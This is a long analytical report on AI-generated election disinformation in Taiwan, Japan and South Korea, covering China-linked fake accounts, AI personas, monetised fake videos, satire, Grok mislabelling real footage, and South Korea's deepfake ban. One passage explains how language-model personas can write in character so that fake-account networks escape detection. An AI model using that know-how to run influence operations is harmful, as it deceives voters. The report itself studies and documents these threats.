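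The crash had nothing to do with an election. A content farm could have used it, and attacked Lai, to earn advertising money, since outrage draws clicks. It could also have been building an audience for later political material. It could have had both motives, because a company can sell advertising and take government contracts. The persistent bias towards one party fits political work better than simply seeking clicks, since mocking KMT politicians would have drawn clicks just as well.

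Taiwanese security agencies described another operation in the final days of the campaign. They said Beijing had set up content farms and Facebook pages, with names such as WeTalk, that automatically republished articles from pro-China media. According to SETN, the operators also wrote columns under the names of dozens of well-known Taiwanese scholars and used AI and fake accounts to spread them. The accounts' activity also followed office hours. Impersonating a scholar in print requires no deepfake and gives readers less to inspect than a video does.

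### The accounts Taiwan reported to Meta

On 20 November, eight days before the vote, Reuters reported on internal Taiwanese government files about Threads, Meta's text-based social network, which is popular in Taiwan. The government had reported nearly 2,700 Threads accounts to Meta for being part of a suspected Chinese campaign. Almost all were less than four months old, according to the Reuters story carried by The Jerusalem Post, *Meta removes thousands of accounts flagged by Taiwan in China influence probe*.

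One of the files analysed 2,400 of the accounts. They fell into 27 clusters of similar Chinese names with different numbers attached, as one would expect if an operator had registered them in batches. About 74 per cent listed their location as China and 1 per cent as Russia, while 25 per cent listed none. The officials concluded that operators "in China or Russia" had created the accounts, probably to influence the local elections.

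The naming pattern is strong evidence that the accounts were produced together, but the conclusion about Russia rests on only about 24 accounts, or 1 per cent of the 2,400. The Chinese locations are more telling but odd, because an operator posing as a Taiwanese voter would want to hide a location in China. Either the operators were careless, or they hadn't yet prepared most of the accounts for use.

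Meta's reply fits the second explanation. A spokesperson said the company had removed the accounts and that its systems had already disabled many of them. The spokesperson called them "low-quality fake accounts" and said that none had posted about election-related topics and most had no followers.

A Taiwanese official gave Reuters a very different description. The official said the accounts often began by posing as ordinary Taiwanese with everyday interests such as fortune-telling. Later they criticised the government and attacked candidates, and finally they said they were so disappointed in the ruling party that they would not vote.

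If the official and Meta were describing the same 2,700 accounts, they can't both be right, because a post that attacks a candidate or announces a decision not to vote concerns the election by any reasonable definition. The official may have been describing a few active accounts from the wider campaign, while Meta was describing the batch it had received. They may also have looked at different times, and an operator could have deleted posts in between. Outsiders can't settle the dispute without a list of the accounts and an archive of their posts.

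Meta is better placed to know, because it can see posts, follower counts and its own removals, but it also has an interest in making the problem sound small. The officials spoke anonymously and worked for a government led by the party under attack. Meta's denial about what the 2,700 accounts had posted deserves more weight than an unnamed official's general description, because it is specific and a counterexample would embarrass the company. If Meta is right, the officials' view that the accounts were meant for the election rests mostly on their creation dates.

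An operator can keep new, empty accounts in reserve, use them to like other posts, or sell them. Most of the accounts behind the 2024 video about Lai's supposed mistresses had been nearly idle for over a year. Meta may therefore have removed part of an operation before it began, which would explain both why the accounts were empty and why officials were alarmed.

The officials also reported to Meta a much more active group of some 260 accounts, which had spread more than 2,150 AI-generated videos. The videos drew about 2.35 million interactions, including comments and shares, according to *中國疑大舉介入台灣選舉！《路透》揭2700可疑帳號、AI影片鎖定沈伯* (曾, 2026). That is an average of about eight videos per account and nearly 1,100 interactions per video, although a few popular clips may account for much of the total. Most of the videos attacked DPP politicians and policies.

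Some of these videos accused Shen of bullying people as a student. The only published evidence on this claim is the anonymous accusation and Shen's denial. As with South Korea's synthetic newsreaders, showing that a video is AI-made doesn't establish whether its claim is true.

Meta's description of accounts without followers or election posts is very unlikely to apply to this group. It probably refers to the Threads batch, in which case it neither contradicts nor confirms the officials' figures for the videos.

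Some news coverage conflated the cases. The summary in SETN's *數千萬觀看！AI深偽片狂攻賴清德、沈伯洋 BBC找到背後「真正兇手」* (2026) presents the removal of the 2,700 accounts as the response to the noxparable videos. The government had reported those accounts to Meta before the BBC investigation was published, and in its files it treated them separately from the accounts that spread AI videos. A reader could easily conclude that Meta had removed the network behind tens of millions of views, but Meta said hardly anyone followed the profiles it removed.

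The noxparable videos may overlap with the 2,150 in the government's files, so adding the totals could count the same clips twice. Both sets attacked the DPP and included videos about Shen. But the journalists selected videos by watermark and account name across several platforms, while the officials counted videos posted by particular accounts.

### Large audiences on Threads and AI personas

On 4 December, six days after the vote, Doublethink Lab published findings on suspected China-linked Threads accounts that had posted thousands of times about the elections. Most of the accounts criticised the DPP. Posts from 100 of them drew more than 25 million views, according to CNA's *Suspected China-linked Threads accounts targeted Taiwan polls with thousands of posts* (2026).

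Meta had described suspected Chinese accounts on the same platform as having almost no followers. Both findings could be right if they concern different accounts. Meta could have removed thousands of empty profiles while a hundred effective ones went on posting. Accounts with few followers can also get many views, because Threads recommends posts to people who don't follow the account. But if the Doublethink accounts were among those Meta removed, Meta's description would be very hard to defend.

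Doublethink Lab is connected to the campaign because Shen helped found the lab and once chaired it. Readers therefore have reason to want the list of accounts and the method, but not to dismiss the findings. The 25 million figure covers the accounts' posts in general, whether a person or a model wrote them, so it doesn't measure how far AI-made material spread.

| Who counted | What they counted | Audience | Made with AI |
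|---|---|---|---|
| BBC Verify and The Reporter | Over 500 videos, most with the noxparable name | Tens of millions of views | The videos |
| Taiwanese officials | Nearly 2,700 Threads accounts | Mostly no followers, according to Meta | The count is of accounts, not AI material |
| Taiwanese officials | Over 2,150 videos from some 260 accounts | About 2.35 million interactions | The videos |
| Doublethink Lab | 100 Threads accounts, from a larger set | Over 25 million views | The count covers posts of any origin |

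Researchers at Vanderbilt University studied the use of AI personas, which are invented social media users whose profiles and posts come from software. Given a description of a persona's age, home town and opinions, a language model can write consistently in character and answer replies in the same voice. This would remove the repeated text that often exposes a network of fake accounts.

Vanderbilt University's Institute of National Security obtained nearly 400 pages of internal documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese AI company with government ties. GoLaxy monitors online networks, identifies influential people and offers technology for shaping public opinion. Almost a year before the vote, Taipei Times (2025), citing the Japanese newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun, reported that the documents pointed to propaganda aimed at Taiwan's 2026 local elections and 2028 presidential election. The documents also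 contained evidence that the company had apparently already run AI-driven campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan.

Internal documents are good evidence of what a company wanted to do, and better than guesses based on posting times. They are weaker evidence of what it achieved, because a firm that sells influence has a reason to exaggerate its abilities to clients. Documents from 2025 also can't show how many personas were active in November 2026.

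According to Webindia123's *US report flags China's use of AI personas in Taiwan's local elections* (2026), The New York Times reported on polling day that Vanderbilt research alleged China was using AI-generated personas and increasingly sophisticated tactics to promote pro-Beijing narratives before the vote. This does not measure what share of the pro-Beijing posts Taiwanese users saw were AI-generated, and Doublethink's figure of 25 million views is not a measure of the audience for Vanderbilt's personas.

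### The result

The KMT won 11 posts, the DPP won ten, and an independent won one, but the DPP's candidates took more votes in total than the KMT's. The DPP had won only five posts in 2022. People could cite the KMT's lead in posts and Shen's defeat in Taipei as evidence that the campaign worked, or the DPP's gains and its lead in votes as evidence that it failed.

Measuring the effect of the videos and accounts would require comparing the result with the same election without them, which nobody can observe. The DPP could have doubled its posts even if the videos reduced its vote everywhere, and Shen could have lost even if the videos took no votes from him.

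The 2022 result is a poor baseline for judging whether online activity affected the 2026 vote. Radio Free Asia points out that domestic issues usually drive Taiwan's local elections. In 2022 the DPP campaigned on national security and resistance to Beijing, and it did so badly that Tsai resigned as party chair. Because that was its worst local result in years, the DPP has a good chance of improving in 2026 whatever happens online.

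Shen's defeat is just as hard to interpret. The KMT already held Taipei, and a DPP candidate had won the city only once, in 1994, when two conservative rivals split the vote. Operators also choose their targets, and if they concentrate on prominent candidates in races that look winnable for the other side, those candidates will often lose for reasons unrelated to the attacks.

Publicity about the videos may also have affected voters. Reuters and the BBC published their findings before the vote, and the Central Election Commission (CEC) ran advertisements in November warning of deepfakes. Some voters may have discounted the videos because of this publicity, while others may have first heard of the drug story from a report debunking it. Sympathy for Shen as Beijing's target could even have won him votes.

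The court recounts in Hualien and Yunlin can correct the vote totals, but they can't show why anyone voted as they did. Lai, Tsai and Shen, the best-known targets of the videos, were not on the ballot in either county.

The operators may not have cared much about who won. One of the security officials who spoke to Reuters said such accounts try to make people "turn against each other" and stay at home, without necessarily backing a candidate. *Tackling doubt and distrust* (Chew, 2026) cites experts who said disinformation can erode trust in democracy even if it doesn't directly change how people vote. It also shows a mid-October social media post in which a Taiwanese politician insinuated that online support for Shen was paid propaganda. Fake accounts have been active for years, which makes such an insinuation easier to believe, but it is also an old campaign insult. The number of mayors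 each party won doesn't show which explanation is right.

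## Domestic fake clips, satire and real footage called fake

Much of the synthetic material in these elections had no suspected foreign link. People made it to earn advertising money, mock a politician or help their own side, and a single clip could serve more than one of these purposes. Japan's lower-house election of 8 February 2026 produced many examples. The official campaign lasted only twelve days, convincing text-to-video tools were cheap by then, and Japan did not yet require labels on AI campaign images and videos. Labels will be mandatory from March 2027, according to Berita Harian's *Jepun wajibkan kandungan AI dalam kempen pilihan raya dilabel mulai Mac* (2026).

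### Invented grandmothers and dancing leaders

A YouTube channel showing AI-generated grandmothers ranting about politics drew nearly six million views, according to The Decoder's *Japan's lower house election becomes a testing ground for generative AI misinformation*, which summarises reporting by The Japan Times. Japan has about 104 million eligible voters, so the channel would have reached less than 6 per cent of them even if every view had come from a different voter. The true share was probably much lower, because people who like a channel tend to watch several of its videos.

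The grandmothers gave fact-checkers little to work with, because a complaint about politicians is usually an opinion.

Invented street interviews misled viewers about what other voters thought. OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Political Videos Spread During Japanese Election* describes fake clips of passers-by supporting a candidate and puts their audience in the millions. Software wrote that summary, so the figure is only a rough guide. Real street interviews are also poor evidence of public opinion, because an editor chooses whom to include, but they at least show that somebody holds the view. With text-to-video software, one person can generate ten fake supporters in an afternoon.

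Other clips used real politicians. One placed two party leaders beside a red, communist-style logo, an edit anyone with an image editor could have made years earlier. In another, which relied more on AI, someone altered a campaign broadcast by the opposition Centrist Reform Alliance to show its co-leaders, Yoshihiko Noda and Tetsuo Saito, dancing together. The video had more than 1.6 million views on X by 2 February, six days before the vote, according to The Star's *Japan election* (2026).

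Viewers could laugh at the dance without believing that the two men had performed it, so the video's view count does not show how many people it deceived. The video may not even have hurt the men, since many voters in Indonesia liked it when Prabowo danced on purpose.

A few popular clips can also make AI fakes look more common than they are. GMO Brand Security, which protects brands from impersonation, and the AI company NABLAS collected about 3.5 million election-related items from X, TikTok and Facebook between 27 January and 7 February. Their *2026年2月衆議院選挙におけるSNS調査報告* (2026) found no marked rise in AI fakes during the campaign. False information in general was more widespread, and about half the voters in a Toyo University survey recalled at least one of five false claims, according to Jiji Press' *False Info Perceived as True by Many Voters in Japan Election* (2026).

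The companies also reported that the share of AI images and videos grew by a factor of up to 1.46. They calculated this by searching for the two dates between which the share rose most. Choosing dates this way will show a rise in almost any series that fluctuates, so the figure is weak evidence of a trend. The finding of no marked rise is also limited, because the companies did not study YouTube, where the grandmothers appeared, and they concluded that outsiders can't reliably identify AI fakes with current technology.

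### What a view is worth

YouTube and TikTok reward accounts that attract many views, which encourages sensational material, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Japan* (2026). On YouTube, the uploader receives 55 per cent of the advertising revenue, so their income depends mainly on the number of views, the share of views that carry a paid advert and the price of each advert. The video's accuracy does not affect that income unless the platform steps in.

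Reporters from the Asahi newspaper interviewed a former government official in his sixties who mass-produced such videos. PRESIDENT Online's *｢嫌中｣｢高市｣動画で2週間50万円稼ぐ…動画を量産する60代元国家公務員が悪びれずに放った｢妻子のため｣* (2026), an extract from their book, describes his switch from anti-China videos to videos about Prime Minister Takaichi. He said he then earned 500,000 yen, or roughly $3,000, in two weeks. YouTube later stopped paying him. He told the reporters he would start another channel, try to keep it from looking mass-produced, and keep supporting his wife and children this way.

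His income shows what high-volume political video can pay, whether or not the maker uses AI. Another man, in his twenties, worked as a subcontractor on AI-made anti-China videos with synthetic voices, and his job included generating pictures of characters and scenes. In Asia Business Daily's *'Efficient Money-Making' Among Strangers... AI-Driven Anti-Chinese Content Spreads in Japan*, he says he had "no particular ideology or grudge against foreigners". He had answered an advert on a recruitment site for someone to edit videos of "overseas reactions criticizing China". Some videos of this kind drew hundreds of thousands of views.

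The two men's videos may not have been about the February election, but their accounts show why a clip's politics are poor evidence of its maker's. The older man changed subjects when a new one made money, and the younger man made hostile videos to order.

Other makers did want to damage particular politicians. The head of an IT company said he had mass-produced videos against other candidates in the Liberal Democratic Party's 2025 leadership race, which Takaichi won. Shimotsuke Shimbun's *技術発展、量産容易に* (2026) reports that he used his own generative AI software and posted the results on social media. The attacks included the phrases "zero practical experience" and "a panda to pull in the crowds".

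A clip about local politics may have been made abroad. Lee (2026) reports in *Aussie street interviews are AI fakes* that videos of Australians giving political opinions in the street were found in June 2026 to be AI-generated, and that users in Sri Lanka ran the Facebook page that posted them. In Japan's election, investigators linked about 400 accounts attacking Takaichi to China. The grandmothers and the invented passers-by spoke to Japanese voters about Japanese politics, but that alone doesn't establish who made them or where.

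The best estimate of what election videos earn comes from a later contest, the September 2026 election for governor of Okinawa. Daisuke Furuta (2026), editor of the Japan Fact-check Center, describes the study in *ネット上の声の大きさと「世論」は別物*. Yuya Shibuya of the University of Tokyo and colleagues, including journalists from regional newspapers, examined the 330 videos that the 50 most-viewed channels posted during the campaign. They assumed that every video carried adverts and that half the views earned money.

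| Assumed payment rate | Total for 330 videos | Average per video |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 830,000 yen | about 2,500 yen |
| Middle | 4.14 million yen | about 12,500 yen |
| High | 13.79 million yen | about 42,000 yen |

These totals cover all kinds of election video, including honest commentary, and the researchers do not treat them as upper and lower limits. Most of the money probably went to a few channels, because views are usually spread very unevenly. Still, the averages suggest why low production costs matter. At the middle rate, a video that took an editor two days would barely be profitable, while one that took half an hour with AI tools could be. A creator can then post many clips, accept that most will earn little, and copy whichever succeeds.

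Shibuya said the biggest problem was that outsiders cannot see who gets paid. Researchers can count views, but only the platform and the uploader know whether a video carried adverts and how much it earned.

A Change.org petition with 35,605 signatures asked platforms to suspend payments for political videos during election campaigns. Its organiser argued that this would restrict nobody's speech, since anyone could still post. They could, but a suspension would also cut the income of commentators who check their facts, and it would not deter partisans and pranksters, who don't need the money. Even creators who lose their payments may keep posting. In August 2026, Asahi reporters found that payments to several channels they followed still seemed to be suspended, yet many channels kept posting. One had published an unverified clip about Venezuelans thanking Takaichi for a statement and was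 still making short political videos, though the reporters could not tell whether it was earning anything.

### The crowd that Grok called fake

During the same campaign, a candidate posted authentic footage of a large crowd at a rally, and Grok, the chatbot on X, labeled it AI-generated.

The episode is a poor example of the liar's dividend, although The Decoder presents it as one. The candidate wanted people to believe real evidence, and the false claim came from Grok rather than from someone who stood to gain from it. The term would apply to a rival who knew the footage was real and quoted Grok anyway, but not to a voter who mistakenly trusted Grok's answer.

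Unless its makers have connected it to a purpose-built deepfake detector, a chatbot asked whether a clip is fake generates a likely-sounding reply, and its error rate at this task hasn't been tested. Compressed footage of a real crowd can also have smeared faces and unreadable signs, which people associate with AI. These could have misled Grok, but its mistake doesn't prove that they did.

Grok also gave wrong answers about footage of crowds at the "No Kings" protests in the United States, and politicians repeated those answers in their own posts, according to That's Nonsense's *Grok inspired Misinformation reveals a premature dependence on “fact Checking AI”*. A chatbot's error can therefore become a partisan claim that seems to have been independently checked. Furuta cites a broader test from 2025, in which public broadcasters in 18 countries examined about 3,000 answers from AI assistants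 and found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent. That test covered questions about the news, so it doesn't show how often the assistants misjudge whether a video is real. Furuta advises looking first at who posted an image, because visible signs of AI are disappearing.

### Looking for the liar's dividend

A documented case needs a genuine recording, a person who knows it is genuine but says AI made it, and a benefit to that person beyond what an ordinary denial would bring. Some well-known disputes in the other three countries resemble such a case but lack one of these elements.

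In Indonesia, people who called the recording of Surya Paloh scolding Anies Baswedan a fake were right. Puma Shen was also telling the truth when he denied being the man taking drugs in a video before Taiwan's 2026 local elections, which fact-checkers confirmed was a deepfake. Because honest and dishonest denials can sound the same, a public that has learned to expect politicians to dismiss real footage as fake (the "liar's dividend") may disbelieve both.

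The Cheng Wen-tsan hotel video is a better candidate for real footage called fake, but nobody established whether it was genuine. Such doubt is easy to mistake for a cover-up. Uncertainty about deepfakes may have protected Cheng if the video was real, but he was the victim if someone forged it.

In South Korea, journalists made a mistake similar to Grok's when they described a fake video confession by President Yoon as a deepfake. He had never made the confession, but the forger had spliced it together from a real speech. Yoon could have used the mistake to disown the original speech as well, but his party's complaint was about the edited video.

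The Taiwanese politician who insinuated that Shen's online support was paid propaganda cast doubt on people rather than on a recording. If the politician knew the supporters were real, the tactic would be close to the liar's dividend, but there is no public evidence of what the politician knew.

A clearer example of a false denial comes from the United States, where Donald Trump said in August 2024 that AI had generated a picture of a large crowd at Kamala Harris's rally in Detroit. The picture was real, as Joffe-Block (2024) explains in *Why false claims that a picture of a Kamala Harris rally was...* The case doesn't establish whether Trump believed his claim, or whether he gained more from it than he would have by calling the crowd small.

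Real footage of a rally is hard to pass off as fake, because thousands of people attend, many of them film, and reporters can compare the pictures. A secret recording of a private meeting is much easier to deny, because few people can confirm it. The most successful false denials would therefore tend to remain unsolved cases like Cheng's, which makes the liar's dividend hard to measure.

### Taiwan's cartoon principal

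Wei Chun-yu, the former KMT official whose studio makes AI-animated satire, first worked with real actors. Before the first recall votes of July 2025, his team filmed a sketch mocking the campaign to remove KMT legislators, in which mahjong players overturn the table when they lose. All the July recalls failed, and Wei told Lianhe Zaobao that he then worried his side's supporters would relax and stay at home for the second round on 23 August.

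His team responded with *Principal Lai'er*, a cartoon about a headmaster who represented President Lai. The name sounds like the English word "liar". The cartoon ridiculed the DPP government and the recall campaign, and also referred to a nuclear power referendum held on the same day as the second round. Wei chose light comedy, hoping to reach people outside his own political circle. The video passed 400,000 views in four days.

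Wei believes the cartoon disrupted his opponents' plans and helped bring out voters for the opposition parties, but he is describing his own work. A decisive effect is unlikely because the July recalls failed before the cartoon existed, which already gave good reason to expect the August ones to fail. The cartoon could still have raised turnout a little. The view count can't show whether that happened, because it includes people outside the voting districts and people who had already made up their minds.

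The studio made its 2026 series, *Brother Cat's Troubles*, entirely with AI. In one episode, about a minute long, a cat on a sofa coughs and says it is time for his medicine. A plump, curly-haired man hurries in with a syringe and says he has "Drug" too, and couldn't get through the day without it. The man's name, which roughly means "Dr Ulcer-Tumour", sounds like "ocean current", a phrase for the excitement around Shen's campaign for mayor of Taipei. The joke refers to disputed remarks Shen had made about drug policy.

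The deepfake of Shen taking drugs circulated in the same campaign, though nothing connects the studio to it. The deepfake put Shen's face on a real man's body and presented it as evidence. The cartoon exaggerated a political argument through an invented character, and nobody could use it to prove that Shen took drugs. However, a voter who knew that both were invented could still come away from either one associating Shen with drugs, and a label would not prevent that.

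The communication researcher Adrian Rauchfleisch told Lianhe Zaobao that AI so far mostly assists and strengthens existing kinds of political communication. Wei's cartoons support that view. Taiwanese satirists were already punning on politicians' names, and the software let a small studio animate the puns for far less money.

### A man with shopping bags

An AI image of a man who looked like Cho Kuk in a South Korean market caused a controversy on 13 May 2026, during Cho's campaign for a parliamentary seat in Pyeongtaek, south of Seoul. The man was identifiable mainly by his party jacket and the setting. The image wasn't obviously satire. Cho's campaign denied making it, and if that is true, the maker could have been an admirer who wanted him to look humble or someone mocking politicians who visit markets at election time.

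The picture had the same effect on a viewer whichever it was. Anyone who took it for a photograph would have formed a false, though minor, belief about how Cho spent his day. Candidates often pose for staged photographs at markets too, but they have to go there to do it.

An NEC official told Korea JoongAng Daily that people often complain when the commission acts against posts "simply made out of fan support". Some politicians also said it was unrealistic to police everything supporters make on their own. They have a point about the volume, and investigating harmless fan pictures is a poor use of time. But a campaign could pass its own material to friendly accounts and call it fan art, so an exemption for fans would need some way to distinguish their work from the campaign's.

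South Korea also had fakes plainly made for financial gain. One showed President Lee Jae Myung encouraging people to invest in an AI platform, and viewers who believed it risked losing money.

### Parody without its label

There is a good case for treating labelled parody as ordinary political speech. Cartoonists and impressionists have long invented words for politicians, and audiences understand that exaggeration is part of the joke. Ridicule is also one of the few ways people without power can answer the powerful. If a hand-drawn Principal Lai'er is lawful, it is hard to see why the same drawing made with software should not be. The software also lets people who can't afford an animator take part.

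The main objection is that viewers often see the joke without the label, as happened with Yoon's fake confession and the altered video of Xi Jinping praising the vote. A "parody" caption labels only the post it appears on, and anyone who downloads the video gets it without the caption.

Metadata, the undisplayed text in a video file that can record when and how the video was made, doesn't solve this. When someone uploads a video, the platform usually compresses it into a new file, and GMO Brand Security found that much of the material on social media had lost its metadata this way. It judged a visible watermark in the picture to be the most accurate sign of AI available. Watermarks survive reposting better, but users can crop or blur them, and a watermark that identifies AI doesn't tell viewers that the clip is a joke.

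The objection is much stronger for realistic parody than for cartoons. The cat on the sofa is recognizable as a joke wherever people send it. The Yoon video looked like a president on television, and viewers could tell it wasn't real only from one word in the caption. Some cases fall in between, such as the Taiwanese video in which a cancer-causing chemical spoke in Lai's voice. Nobody would mistake a talking chemical for the president, but someone could extract the audio and share it as a recording of him.

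When someone removes the label from a satirical clip and presents it as real, that person creates the deception, so the original maker shouldn't necessarily be punished. But people who remove labels are often anonymous, while satirists who label their work are usually easy to find. A law against realistic fakes may therefore mostly catch people who tried to be honest.

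## South Korea's ban on campaign deepfakes

Of the four countries, South Korea has the strictest law on AI in campaigns. It bans campaigning with realistic AI-made images, sound or video during the 90 days before a vote, even if the material is labelled and the person shown has consented. Campaigning with AI Yoon, which the NEC allowed in 2022, would now be a crime during that period.

### How a labelling rule became a ban

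The NEC's 2022 standard required labels on deepfakes and prohibited false or defamatory ones, according to the legal newspaper 한국법률일보. When a special committee of the National Assembly discussed deepfakes in November 2023, its members first leaned towards a similar rule. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that they even discussed how AI could make campaigning cheaper. Jang Dong-hyeok, a committee member who later became leader of the People Power Party, objected that fake videos were hard to define in law and easy to abuse. His argument helped turn the committee towards a complete ban in the run-up to elections.

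The committee looked at California's 60-day restriction on election deepfakes but chose 90 days. It took that period from an existing rule that bars South Korean legislators from publishing reports on their own work before a general election.

A ban also needs a definition, so Jang's objection doesn't obviously favour a ban. But a ban spares officials from deciding which realistic fakes deceive people and which are harmless. That judgement takes time, and during a campaign the losing side can easily call it biased.

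According to Asia Business Daily's *'Deepfake Election Campaign' Ban Law Passes Subcommittee of Political Reform Special Committee*, Kim Young-bae, the Democratic Party's lead member on the committee, announced a cross-party deal on 4 December 2023 and said he had expected more controversy. The amendment to the Public Official Election Act became law on 28 December and took effect on 29 January 2024, 18 days after the 90-day period before that April's election would have begun.

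### What the law covers

Article 82-8 forbids people to produce, edit, distribute, show or post campaign deepfakes, so both the maker of a clip and someone who forwards it can break the law. The ban covers artificial sound, images or video made with AI or similar technology that are hard to tell from reality and are used for campaigning. Campaigning means trying to get someone elected or defeated, and a simple expression of opinion doesn't count. The ban also covers deepfakes of invented people, such as a newsreader who attacks a candidate.

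Anyone who breaks the ban faces up to seven years in prison or a fine of 10 million to 50 million won (about $7,000 to $34,000). Outside the 90-day ban, campaigners may use realistic AI material if they label it, and failing to do so carries a fine of up to 10 million won, according to Verfassungsblog's *Every Fake You Make* (2024). If the unlabelled material also contains a false statement about a candidate, the maker faces a heavier sentence under a separate offence.

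The NEC published more detailed guidance in March 2026, in its casebook for that June's local elections. Editing by hand in a program such as Photoshop or Paint does not count as AI, but using the AI functions in newer versions does. By that standard, the spliced Yoon confession would fall outside the ban, although police investigated it under this clause.

The ban covers voice clones and synthetic video but exempts text, including screenshots of chatbot-written text. It therefore does not cover the cheap written propaganda that forecasters expected from language models. A campaign could publish thousands of AI-written posts in its last week, subject only to the general laws on falsehood and defamation.

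The casebook sets a low threshold for realism. Officials disregard whether a viewer could spot the fake by studying it closely or knowing the context. A picture of Lee Jae-myung in a prison cell can therefore break the law even if every voter knew he was out campaigning. Cartoons are usually allowed, but one that gives a character a candidate's voice, even from a genuine recording, may break the law if viewers could mistake the scene for a real event.

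During the 90 days, parties may still use realistic AI content in their ordinary activities, legislators may use it in reports on their own work where the law otherwise permits such reports, and anyone may use it to encourage people to vote. None of these uses may support a candidate. The rules are stricter for a legislator's supporters than for the legislator, because the NEC regards a third party's realistic AI video about a legislator's record as campaigning.

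The ban also applies to older posts. A clip that was legal in February 2026 because it carried a label became illegal on 5 March, when the 90-day period began, unless the person who posted it took it down.

The AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, requires providers of generative AI to tell users that AI produced the output, and to make this especially clear when the output could pass for real. The government said it would hold off on fines for at least a year. The duty applies to the company that offers the service, not to a voter who posts a clip made with it. The company's label doesn't protect that voter, because labelled campaign deepfakes are still illegal during the 90 days.

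### How the NEC handles a post

The authorities use both staff and software to look for illegal posts. Since December 2025 the NEC has had a 440-member team for false information and defamation. The team can check suspicious files with Aegis, a detector that the National Forensic Service developed with the Korea Electronics Technology Institute. The interior ministry and the forensic service also prepared a newer detection model for the June 2026 elections. It analyses the overall flow of a video while searching particular areas, such as the face, for traces of manipulation. *Over 10,000 'AI·deepfake illegal election materials' proliferated during the presidential election* (Ahn, 2026) reports that the model was about 92 per cent accurate in tests.

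That figure doesn't separate missed fakes from false alarms. A person also still has to decide whether the video looks real and whether it is meant to increase or reduce someone's votes.

The words posted with a deepfake can establish its purpose. In April 2025 the NEC warned that it would be illegal to post a clone of a candidate's voice with a message of support, or a deepfake with a call to defeat the candidate, according to 한국법률일보's *6·3 제21대 대통령선거에서 지지하는 예비후보자의 딥보이스 음성 또는 딥페이크 이미지를 제작해*. The NEC issued the warning during a craze for AI profile pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli, when many people were making AI images for the first time.

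Once officials decide that a post is illegal, they can ask the user who posted it or the website operator to delete it. Whoever receives the request must comply without delay. The operator must tell the user about the request and the right to object. The operator can object within three days of the request, and the user within three days of the removal. Objections go to the election commission that made the request. Candidates can also ask a website operator to delete a post, and turn to the commission if the operator refuses.

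At a meeting in April 2025, the NEC told Naver, Kakao and other South Korean internet companies that a deepfake broke the law if there was any possibility that voters would misunderstand it, according to Asia Business Daily's *Fake Videos Created with 'Deepfake' Related to Presidential Election Prohibited*. In the Gyeongnam case, however, police did not find the disputed videos realistic enough to be an offence. Officials might therefore request the removal of a post that is not realistic enough for prosecutors to charge its maker.

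Foreign platforms remove illegal election posts much more slowly than domestic ones. Asia Business Daily's *Rep. Jung Heeyong* gives NEC figures for all such posts that officials found in the two elections of 2022 and the elections of 2024 and 2025. Domestic platforms took an average of 3.5 days to delete a post, and foreign platforms took 13.6. The official campaign for the 2026 local elections lasted 13 days, so at that average, a post published on a foreign platform on the first day would have stayed up until after the polls closed.

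Altogether, 11,105 posts were still online when the NEC compiled the figures, some of them almost four years after the election they concerned. Facebook and Instagram had 8,338, X had 1,374 and YouTube had 202. But these figures are a poor guide to how quickly platforms remove deepfakes, because only 10,898 of the 251,379 illegal posts were deepfakes. About 70 per cent of the illegal posts broke the rules on publishing opinion polls, and a platform may well act faster on a fake video of a candidate than on an improperly reported poll.

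### Warnings, fines and complaints

Most deepfake cases end with a removal request. In more serious cases, the NEC can issue a warning, ask the authorities to investigate or file a criminal complaint. It filed its first complaint under the ban on 29 May 2025, against three YouTube channel operators. MLex's *First enforcement of election law on AI deepfakes reported in South Korea* (2025) describes the first fines, which came that December. The election commission of a small city in North Gyeongsang Province fined two people 5 million won each, half the maximum, for breaking the labelling rule.

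On 9 February 2026, the NEC filed a complaint against Park Seong-jin, the would-be mayoral candidate in Ulsan who posted an invented news bulletin about himself. The 90-day ban had not yet begun, and the NEC accused him of using a deepfake to spread false information. His was the first deepfake case of the 2026 elections. Korea JoongAng Daily called it the first report to police since the deepfake provisions became law, but the complaint against the YouTubers came eight months earlier.

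By 20 May 2026 the NEC had requested the removal of 8,832 posts. It had also filed two complaints, requested one investigation and issued 32 warnings, or one of these steps for every 252 removal requests. It reserved these steps for intentional or malicious cases, which suggests that officials considered most of the other posts less serious. However, one case can involve dozens of posts, many accounts are anonymous, and collecting evidence takes longer for a complaint than for a removal. The Gyeongnam commission, for example, did not ask prosecutors to investigate until nine days after this count.

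Deepfakes were also a small part of the NEC's wider enforcement work. By 31 May it had acted on 1,482 violations of all kinds in the local elections and filed 270 criminal complaints, according to Yang (2026), in *Election watchdog vows all-out enforcement push in final stretch of local elections*. Most of the examples it gave were old-fashioned offences. One person had offered voters money to persuade a rival to withdraw, and a candidate who lost a primary had demanded cash from the finalists in exchange for an endorsement.

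Police set up a task force on false information in October 2025, and prosecutors formed election teams across the country in January 2026. On 26 February the acting heads of both promised to trace the people who made and first spread fakes, including those using foreign servers, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Authorities vow 'strict punishment' for the creation, spread of AI deepfake videos*. The prime minister, Kim Min-seok, held the usual pre-election meeting of ministers on 14 April, more than a month earlier than in previous years. In its press release, the government gave the threat from AI fakes as the reason.

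By 27 May police had caught 921 people suspected of spreading smears and false information, 550 of them since the week of that meeting. After the vote, the total for all election offences was 4,191, according to Asia Business Daily's *From Deepfakes to Assault* (2026). Both totals include people who used no AI. The police began four months of intensive investigation, and the deadline for bringing charges was 3 December 2026.

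### Why the counts don't measure harm

Officials and newspapers often cite the number of removal requests as evidence of a growing threat. Requests rose from 388 in the 2024 National Assembly election to 10,510 in the 2025 presidential election, or 27 times as many. In 2026 they had already reached 10,319 a week before the vote, according to Asia Business Daily's *Surge in Election Campaign 'Deepfake Posts' Violations*. The NEC made about 212 requests a day in the week to 27 May, and at that rate the total would have been roughly 11,800 by polling day.

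The daily averages below are rough because they depend on when the counting began. The 2024 count starts on the day the law took effect, the 2025 count on 9 April, when the NEC set up special teams, and the 2026 count on the first day of the ban.

| Election | What officials counted | Days | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Assembly 2024, to 16 February | 129 violations | 19 | 7 |
| National Assembly 2024, whole period | 388 removal requests | 73 | 5 |
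| President 2025 | 10,510 removal requests | 56 | 188 |
| Local 2026, to 20 May | 8,832 removal requests | 77 | 115 |
| Local 2026, to 27 May | 10,319 removal requests | 84 | 123 |

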